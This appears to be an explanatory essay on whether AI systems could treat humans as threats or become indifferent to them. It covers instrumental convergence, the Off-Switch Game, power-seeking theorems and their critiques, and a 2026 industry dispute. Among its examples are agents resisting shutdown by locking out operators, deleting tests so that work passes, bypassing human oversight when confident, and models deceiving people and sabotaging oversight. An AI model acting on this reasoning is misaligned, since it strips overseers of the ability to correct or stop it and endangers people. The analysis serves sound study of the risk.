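# Could a machine come to see humans as a threat or stop caring about them, and has recent AI progress made that more urgent?

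## What does it mean to say that a machine could turn against humans or stop caring about them?

Some of the researchers who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems think that later systems could escape human control and do enormous damage, perhaps killing everyone, though sceptics have called this science fiction. People usually describe the worry in psychological terms, saying that a machine might turn against its makers, see them as a threat, or not care what happens to them. The worry can also be stated more literally, as one about software that selects actions in pursuit of goals, and much of this version is older than the personal computer.

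Doomsday scenarios generally fall into two groups, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. In one, a self-improving AI comes to control people; in the other, a rogue state or criminals use AI as a weapon. The second is misuse, where the machine may do exactly what its user wants. The subject here is loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Writers call this an existential risk when the outcome could be human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

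### The basic terms

Most of the systems in the current debate are large language models, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers first train such a model to predict text, so that after "The capital of France is" it gives a high probability to "Paris". They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

A model that only answers questions can do little by itself, but an AI agent uses software tools to take actions over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the shift from chatbots to agents within the company. Between 2023 and 2025, people there asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors. From 2025 on, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. An agent may also browse the internet and operate other computer systems, and Business Today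 points out that mistakes can pile up before a person steps in.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks an agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, a well-aligned agent fixes the software, while a misaligned one might delete the tests so that none can fail.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. A chess program's final goal is checkmate. Keeping its queen is an instrumental goal, so the program will give the queen away when that leads to mate. Having a goal here means only that the system's choices tend towards the same outcome from many different starting positions, not that it longs for that outcome. Instrumental goals matter to the debate because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share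 some instrumental ones, such as staying in operation.

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI system that is better than even the best people at almost every cognitive task, including chemistry, programming, negotiation and forgery. An AI might be dangerous before it reaches that level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI need only surpass enough human capabilities to become "very useful or very dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

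### Three claims that people run together

An agent that manages a large computing centre might have the task of finishing a long calculation. If it learns from the staff calendar that the operators plan to shut the centre down for repairs before the calculation ends, and it changes their passwords, it is treating people as a threat to its goal.

Now imagine that nobody plans a shutdown, but the agent draws so much electricity that a hospital on the same grid loses power. This is usually called indifference. The agent gives the patients' welfare no weight in its decisions, and never did, but it isn't hostile to them.

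In a final version, the agent at first uses less power during the hours when the hospital needs the most. Its developers then train it further, rewarding it only for finished calculations. After some months, it has lost the concern it had for people and draws power at all hours.

Seeing people as a threat, being indifferent to them and ceasing to care about them are different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. An agent that treats people as a threat has to represent them in some detail, including what they know and what they are likely to do next, while an indifferent agent need not represent them at all. If concern can fade, a system that passes a test at release may still behave differently a year later. An agent can also be both indifferent and hostile, since one that gives people no weight has no reason to spare those who get in its way. But an agent could give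 people some weight and still lock out its operators if it gave more weight to its task. Whether a very capable machine could be indifferent at all depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

### "Seeing" and "caring" without a mind

None of this requires that the machine be conscious or that it hate anyone. An old and simple program shows why. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described the machines that then played checkers. The simplest kind gave a numerical weight to quantities such as the pieces gained or lost and the mobility of those remaining, and played the move with the highest total:

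score of a move = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

A learning machine also went through the record of past play between games and changed its weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

We can add to the sum a term for human welfare, with a weight w_H, which is zero in an indifferent machine and starts above zero but falls with further learning in a machine that stops caring. A machine can treat people as a threat without this term, because it predicts what will happen after each of its actions, including how people might respond. A checkers program likewise represents its opponent's possible replies and picks moves that prevent the bad ones, though nobody supposes that it resents its opponent.

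A large language model has no explicit list of what it values. It consists of billions of numbers, none of them labelled "human welfare", so the weight it gives to people is a pattern in its choices. If two options differ only in what happens to a bystander, and that difference never affects the model's choice, it does not care about the bystander in the sense that matters here. It sees people as a threat if it represents them as likely to block its goal and would choose differently if it did not. Researchers can in principle check both. A model's own expressions of concern are weak evidence either way, because it learned from human writing, in which such expressions are common.

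Some philosophers would reply that only a conscious being can really care about anything. They may be right, in which case we use "care" figuratively when we apply it to software. But if software cuts off a hospital's power, the harm is the same whether or not the software is conscious.

### From Turing to the Statement on AI Risk

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them "to take control" at some stage. He said little about how or why they would.

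Wiener, also a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a mechanism using the example of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The instruction left out part of what he wanted, and the machine worked faster than he could follow. Wiener thought that because of this speed, people could lose control even if they kept a working off switch, since they might not learn in time that they should use it. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they get no signals about where their limbs are. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely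 a colorful imitation of it". He applied the same point to war. If a machine learns from war games whose rules for winning do not match what a country wants, it may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

In Wiener's factory example, the machine causes harm by carrying out its owner's objective literally. The Korea Times recently summarised him as warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives, which is not quite his argument. He did suspect that obedience has limits, however. He observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

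The statistician I. J. Good then argued that the change could come suddenly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, although modern writers often cite him as a prophet of doom.

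For decades few people drew practical conclusions from any of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the arguments to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the success of large language models brought them into politics. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gives no mechanism, probability or date, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it. Critics replied that it distracted from harms AI was already causing.

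Concern then declined for a while. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent and made a backlash inevitable.

### The dispute of September 2026

The argument returned to the news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

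Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was his personal estimate, though some press reports credited it to Coxon or to the company. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He called the risk from current models "low", according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

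On 12 September, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He cited the speed of progress since the summer and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In a passage that appears in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

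Altman agreed that the industry should set a slower pace. President Trump refused, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. In International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said she suspected that some of the messaging was marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Her suspicion is reasonable, but it fits Coxon badly because he had just left the industry, and a motive for saying something is a poor guide to whether it is true.

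### How likely, how bad, how soon, and what waiting costs

Much of the debate is hard to follow because people are answering different questions about the risk: how likely the bad outcome is, how bad it would be, how soon it could come, or how much would be lost by acting later instead of now. In the rest of this discussion, "urgency" means how much would be lost by waiting.

A risk can be grave without being urgent. The Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable. That is close to certain and as bad as anything could be for whoever still lives here, yet humanity loses nothing by leaving the problem for another century. Some invented numbers show how this works for a less remote danger. Say that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening if nobody does anything, and that a programme of safety work would cut the chance to 5%. If the work does equally well whether it starts today or in five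 years, the risk is serious and waiting costs nothing. If a start in five years would only bring the chance down to 9%, then waiting costs four percentage points. Roughly,

urgency = (chance of disaster if work starts later − chance if it starts now) × size of the loss.

How soon a danger might arrive affects its urgency only in relation to how long the safeguards take to prepare. A danger thirty years away is urgent if the safeguard takes thirty years to build, while one two years away may not be if a month's work would deal with it. Waiting can even help if people would learn enough in the meantime to do the work better.

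The formula also assumes that the chance of disaster depends on what people do. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that developers and governments can change the risk, and that it is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is about likelihood and severity, with a loose date attached. It does not by itself show that waiting would do harm, though his remark about the missing plan suggests that it would. Coxon's position is mostly about timing. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction at present, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, but he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It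 Could Kill Us*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, is far less definite, describing the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous". This ambiguity does not show that there is time to spare, since a danger with no known date may come early.

In a passage in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), Amodei wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and they used that time to advance alignment. Someone who doubts that another year of alignment research would achieve much could accept everything Amodei believes about the danger and still see little gain in a delay of that length.

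## Why would a machine treat humans as a threat?

The agent locked its operators out of the computing centre because they could stop its calculation. A number of researchers think that nearly any goal can lead to this kind of behaviour. If only an odd goal or a careless instruction can, developers can avoid it with some effort.

### The instrumental convergence argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it its standard form in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. It goes roughly as follows:

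1. A capable agent has a final goal and picks its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For almost any goal, the agent will achieve more if it keeps running and keeps that goal.
3. So it has an instrumental reason to stay in operation and to leave its goal as it is.
4. People can switch it off, and people can retrain it to have a different goal.
5. So it has a reason to prevent people from doing either.

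A machine could try to avoid being shut down even if nobody built in a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports Omohundro's point that a robot could be indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, and still avoid death when death would keep it from its goal. The paper also repeats a shorter version from Stuart Russell, one of its authors, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has this reason to stay on.

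The reasoning about goals is similar. If a chess-playing agent foresaw that its developers were about to retrain it to play Go, it would expect to win fewer games of chess, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal.

Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals also includes better thinking, better technology and more resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. The machine in Minsky's story treats people more as raw material than as a threat, and it would have used them even if they couldn't stop it.

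Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, say the conflict with people would arise when users try to correct the system. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, users are likely to discover at some point that the system isn't doing what they wanted. They then try to shut it down or change its goal, which the system has an instrumental reason to prevent. If the system is also far better than people at planning and persuasion, users may not succeed.

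But the five steps show only that the agent has some reason to resist. Other reasons might outweigh it, and much of the later literature is about whether they would.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the problem as a small game that they could solve exactly. A robot is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

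Imagine a household robot that is about to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that she needs some of them, in which case it is worth −20. The owner knows what is in the box.

| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | Owner needs them (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
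| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If the robot asks, the owner lets it throw out rubbish and stops it otherwise, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving its off switch alone is therefore better by 6 than the robot's next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is strictly best whenever the human always chooses what is best for her and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot benefits because it learns from her decision. If she doesn't press the switch, the action must have been good, and if she does, the robot has avoided a mistake.

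Now suppose the robot is certain the papers are rubbish, and the owner, who is attached to them, wrongly stops it one time in ten. Deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting is worth 10. She is now an obstacle to the robot, even though it is working entirely for her benefit. A robot that is certain what its owner wants will defer to her only if she never makes a mistake.

Certainty is an extreme case, so it is worth asking how much confidence would be enough. Say that the owner makes the wrong call one time in ten in both directions, and let p be the probability that the robot gives to the papers being rubbish. Then

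value of deferring = 0.9 × 10p + 0.1 × (−20)(1 − p) = 11p − 2

value of acting = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

The two are equal when p is 18/19, or about 95%. The robot does better to ask if p is lower than that and to go ahead without asking if p is higher. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but there will usually be one if the owner makes mistakes.

A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car is justifiably confident that it should drive safely to school. An overconfident machine reasons the same way, but its confidence is mistaken, so it bypasses even a competent adult.

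Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't pick anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of available actions. They also admit that the robot in their game learns what the human wants only from her choice. If it had other sources of information, it might do best to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

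A more basic limit is that this robot learns from its owner's decision only because it already aims to serve her. Her wishes would be irrelevant to a robot with some other goal. If acting is worth 10 by that goal and she would stop the robot half the time, deferring is worth only 5, so the robot has no reason to welcome her interference. Omohundro described this case. Earlier work on it by Nate Soares and others achieved, at best, a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

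### Counting goals

The Off-Switch Game considers one goal at a time, but instrumental convergence is a claim about almost all goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to count the goals for which it holds. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which is higher for states that are better under that goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible over time.

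Suppose an agent can reach any of four states and will then stay there. One state is "off" and the other three are rooms. If the agent's goal gives each state a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. "Off" is therefore best for only a quarter of goals, and an optimal agent would avoid shutdown for the other three quarters. With a hundred end states, including "off", it would avoid shutdown for 99% of goals.

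The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only six of them. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements of this kind when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

They define the power of an agent in a state as how well it can do from there, on average, across many different goals:

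Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent can't control it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three places, the power rises to 3/4.

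At one point in Pac-Man, for example, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of different end states by going elsewhere. For most reward functions, the best policy is therefore not to go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's own scoring system.

In the toy case, room A is also best only one time in four, so the robot usually won't choose to stay there either. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that could idle in the middle of a room, which for most goals won't stay in that spot. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, whereas it can pass through the middle of the room on its way somewhere better.

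Turner and colleagues expect that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", and they conjecture that such agents would gather resources to the detriment of others. They have not proved the conjecture, and they write that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. They define power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent can often gain it without taking any from people.

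### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would probably make. He uses a generous test, counting a means as convergent if the agent is more likely than chance to choose it (a probability above 1/n for n options).

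Most of Bostrom's list fails even this test. In any one-off decision between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either, so the agent is as likely as not to prefer its own survival. With three or more options, Gallow finds some biases, though they can be small. In one example the options have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, and the most likely is the one that leaves the least to chance. He also finds a bias towards preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom thought, and another towards having more choices later, but none towards survival as such, resources or self-improvement. A novel and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by staying alive.

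This is consistent with the toy case, where the agent avoided "off" for three goals in four, because an agent that declines to shut down there can still pick the best of three rooms. If declining led to one fixed outcome, the odds would be even, as Gallow says. He accepts the part of the theorem that describes a bias towards having more choices later. But he thinks the bias against uncertainty partly counteracts it, and in an online discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he wrote that he had "no idea" which would be stronger in a particular decision. He also allows an agent to have preferences about how it reaches an outcome. For example, an agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to stop calculating to dismantle humanity.

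Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has reason to protect its goals. The 2025 paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to do so. Gallow finds a bias towards protecting goals but no rule requiring it, and he gives an example of an agent that can best achieve its goal by changing it. The agent wants only to push the left-hand button as often as possible, and the right-hand button would give it a desire to push the left-hand one forever. It is hard to think of a realistic example, though.

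Pushing the left-hand button makes the agent want to push the right-hand one, so the agent can't act on its current goal without losing it.

Something useful to an agent may still not be worth pursuing. Bostrom argues that because resources would help with most goals, most agents will probably seek them. Gallow replies that a billion dollars would help him too, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because it would take a long time and he would likely fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk. This argument seems right for resources but is less reassuring about off switches, because an agent may be able to prevent shutdown with very little effort, for instance by locking a door on its way to the shop.

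### Trained goals are not random draws

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the whole approach is flawed from the start because the theorems include almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Developers choose a reward function deliberately, train the system, look at what it does and train it again. A count of the goals an agent might have had without this process is poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

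In a later version of the critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the point with an old lady who needs help crossing a street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal of some kind. Yet this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing was never likely to give him those other values, and the number of bad options has little effect on how likely that was.

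Thorstad also shows that counting states can give strange results. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are seven such states and three rooms, and the rewards are random, the best state is in Dreamland seven times in ten. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, which would be an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but someone who gives it can no longer infer much from "off" being only one state among many.

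Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. I don't think we can use the three-in-four figure from the toy case to estimate how likely a real system is to resist shutdown.

That does not refute the coffee robot example, however. Developers mostly reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that stops halfway doesn't finish. The goals that come from this kind of training are not random, and they give an agent a reason to avoid interruption. The robot's goal in the Off-Switch Game wasn't drawn at random either, and the robot bypassed its owner because it was confident and she made mistakes.

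Some later theorems are meant to account for training directly. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Many different goals can fit an agent's training equally well and differ only in situations that training never covered. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* treats this as a caution against applying any of the theorems to trained systems. Developers can also train a system to accept shutdown, which changes the set of goals that fit its training.

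Thorstad also argues that to get from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, one has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that people permanently lost theirs. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He doubts that systems with a good grasp of human morality would pursue power that far. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, its answer ruled out giving everyone tumours for research.

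This is decent evidence that the model understands why the plan is monstrous. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would do as an agent with a task to finish, since people too can explain why something is wrong and then do it. Experiments in which models face a shutdown during a task provide more direct evidence.

### Striking first

Besides deciding whether to press a switch, people can see the danger coming and act on it, and a capable machine could predict that they will. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this as a conflict between humanity and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. They conclude that the two sides would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does.

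The payoffs below are invented but have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5 points by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 otherwise. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if neither had attacked. For humans, an attack might only mean deleting the AI or retraining it until nothing of its old goal is left.

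In a strict prisoner's dilemma, the conflict doesn't depend on fear, although people often describe it that way. Each side would attack even if it were sure that the other was peaceful, because 5 is more than 3. Fear matters in a slightly different game, where the 5s are replaced by 2s and victory is worth less than peace. Each side then prefers peace with a peaceful opponent and attacks only if it thinks the other will probably attack. If q is the probability that the other side attacks, keeping the peace is worth 3(1 − q) and attacking is worth 2(1 − q) + q, so attacking is better when q is above one half. Two sides that both want peace could still destroy each other because neither trusts the other, and each may know that the other is making the same calculation.

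Which game better describes the conflict depends on how much each side would gain by winning, which nobody knows for machines that don't exist yet. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that existing law makes the conflict worse. That seems plausible because a company can delete its AI system whenever it likes, and the system can't own anything or hold anyone to a promise, so it has very little to gain from peace.

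Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the private law rights that corporations already have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. They think a right against needless harm, like the one some animals have, would not be enough, because it would not give the two sides a reason to deal with each other, as trade would. If both sides expect to gain from trading for years, the value of peace might rise from 3 to 6, which is more than the 5 from a successful attack. Attacking is then no longer the best move against a peaceful opponent, though each side still needs some assurance that the other will stay peaceful.

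The remedy works only if several conditions hold. Property must be useful for the AI's goals, and the proposal relies on instrumental convergence for this, since resources are useful for so many goals. People must also have something to sell that the AI can't make or seize more easily, which could stop being true as machines improve. If a successful attack were worth 20 to the AI, trade worth 6 would not deter it. Courts must be able to enforce contracts against a very capable machine, and against a government that wants to confiscate the machine's property. And if the AI is misaligned, every successful trade gives it more resources to use if the peace breaks down.

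### Does the urge to dominate come from evolution?

One objection is that these arguments project human nature onto machines. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now runs AMI Labs, argued in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and status, and those who didn't care about survival left few descendants. A machine has no such history, so it could be extremely intelligent without wanting to rule anyone.

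This is a good answer to people who assume that intelligence brings ambition, but it doesn't really address the argument from Omohundro and Bostrom, who don't assume any such drive. The coffee robot resists because someone is about to stop it from fetching coffee, and Turner and colleagues derive their result from the structure of the environment, without assuming any instincts.

LeCun and Zador's point does limit the danger, though. An animal with a survival instinct clings to life in all circumstances, whereas a machine with purely instrumental reasons to survive would resist being shut down only when that helped with its task. If its tasks were short, it would have little reason to resist. But large language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots who fight for their lives. A model might imitate some of that behaviour without having evolved a survival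 instinct.

LeCun has since put more weight on other arguments. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as telling an audience in Seoul on 12 October that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers won't appear suddenly. These claims are mostly about how soon the danger could arrive and how well developers can prepare for it. Someone could accept them all and still think that a much more capable agent would have reason to stop people from switching it off.

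### Would a machine protect the people it needs?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay, that an intelligent machine would want to keep us alive. AI systems can't maintain themselves and depend on people to mine metals, build power plants, make chips and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it needs humanity as much as we need oxygen-producing plants, and would try to preserve us. Richards and colleagues therefore expect mutual dependence between people and AI to be far more likely than competition.

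The argument that a machine would protect the people it depends on relies partly on instrumental convergence. A machine has reason to protect its suppliers only if it has reason to keep running, as Omohundro claimed it would. But the engineers who keep the power on can also turn it off, so a machine that depends on them has reason both to keep them alive and working and to make sure they can't cut the supply. Farmers, similarly, look after the cattle they depend on but keep them fenced in. Dependence is therefore a better argument against extinction than against loss of control, and it protects only as many people as the machine needs.

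The argument also fails if machines can do the maintenance, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. If mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all fully automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources. They think this is a long way off because robotics is developing much more slowly than software. They also think each big step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. A machine that planned ahead might foresee this too, and cooperate with people until it no longer needed them.

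The essay also disputes the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, about 370 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues are right that this was not a contest of intelligence, but it also suggests that one form of life can help wipe out others without treating them as a threat.

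## Could a machine be indifferent to humans, or lose the concern it had?

Land plants helped wipe out other species in the Late Devonian without any intent to harm them. A machine that gave people no weight in its decisions could do similar damage while pursuing an unrelated goal. Whether such a machine is possible is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to build one.

### The orthogonality thesis

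Bostrom's 2012 paper is also the source of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at finding means to an end, and this skill doesn't settle what the end should be. A chess program, like Wiener's checkers machine, plays the move with the highest score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the program searches for ways to get checkmated as thoroughly as it used to search for ways to win, and a faster computer would make it better at either.

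The word "almost" leaves room for exceptions. A thermostat can't have the goal of reforming the tax code, because it can't represent a tax code, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out indifference to humans, which only requires a goal that leaves them out.

But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent. That conclusion needs a further premise about how machines get their goals. One could argue that indifference is likely because most conceivable goals don't mention human welfare, but Thorstad objects that training doesn't pick goals at random.

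Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values", such as the value that killing all humans is wrong (quoted in Swoboda and colleagues). She might mean that intelligence itself brings concern for others. A defender of this view could say that the chess program is a poor counterexample because it understands nothing, whereas a mind that understood why killing is wrong would have some motivation not to kill. Philosophers have long disputed whether that motivation comes from the understanding or from something else in human nature. Psychopaths are the usual counterexample to the idea that it comes from understanding, since many seem to know what others consider wrong without being much moved by it.

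Mitchell might also mean that the systems people actually build, which are trained on human writing and supervised by humans, would probably end up caring about people. This reading is more plausible and is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Language models already contain a lot of information about human values, so the outcome depends largely on whether training makes them act on it.

### How leaving people out does harm

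The agent in the earlier example runs a computing centre on the same grid as a hospital. The grid can give the centre 95 megawatts without affecting anyone, and another 5 if the hospital loses power. The centre completes one calculation an hour for each megawatt it receives.

| Plan | Calculations per hour | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the hospital's supply alone | 95 | 0 |
| Take the hospital's supply | 100 | 1,000 |

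The harm is in the same units as the calculations, so a blackout is as bad as losing 1,000 of them. The agent picks the plan with the highest score:

score = calculations − w_H × harm

If w_H is zero, the agent takes the hospital's power because 100 is more than 95, and it would do the same for any gain, however small. At the proper weight of 1, the blackout plan scores −900. The two plans score equally when w_H is 0.005, so an agent with a weight even slightly above that would leave the patients alone. A small amount of concern is enough here because the agent gives up so little by sparing the hospital.

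If the engineers added a rule against taking power from hospitals, the agent might instead take it from the town's water pumps, which the engineers also forgot to mention.

### How training could leave concern out, or only imitate it

In the hospital case, as in Wiener's bottle factory, the objective was wrong from the start. Developers of language models rarely write down an objective this way, but they choose what to reward. If they reward an agent for code that passes its tests, they also reward any trick that makes the tests pass. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned such tricks on real coding tasks. The models deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, though they didn't become broadly malicious.

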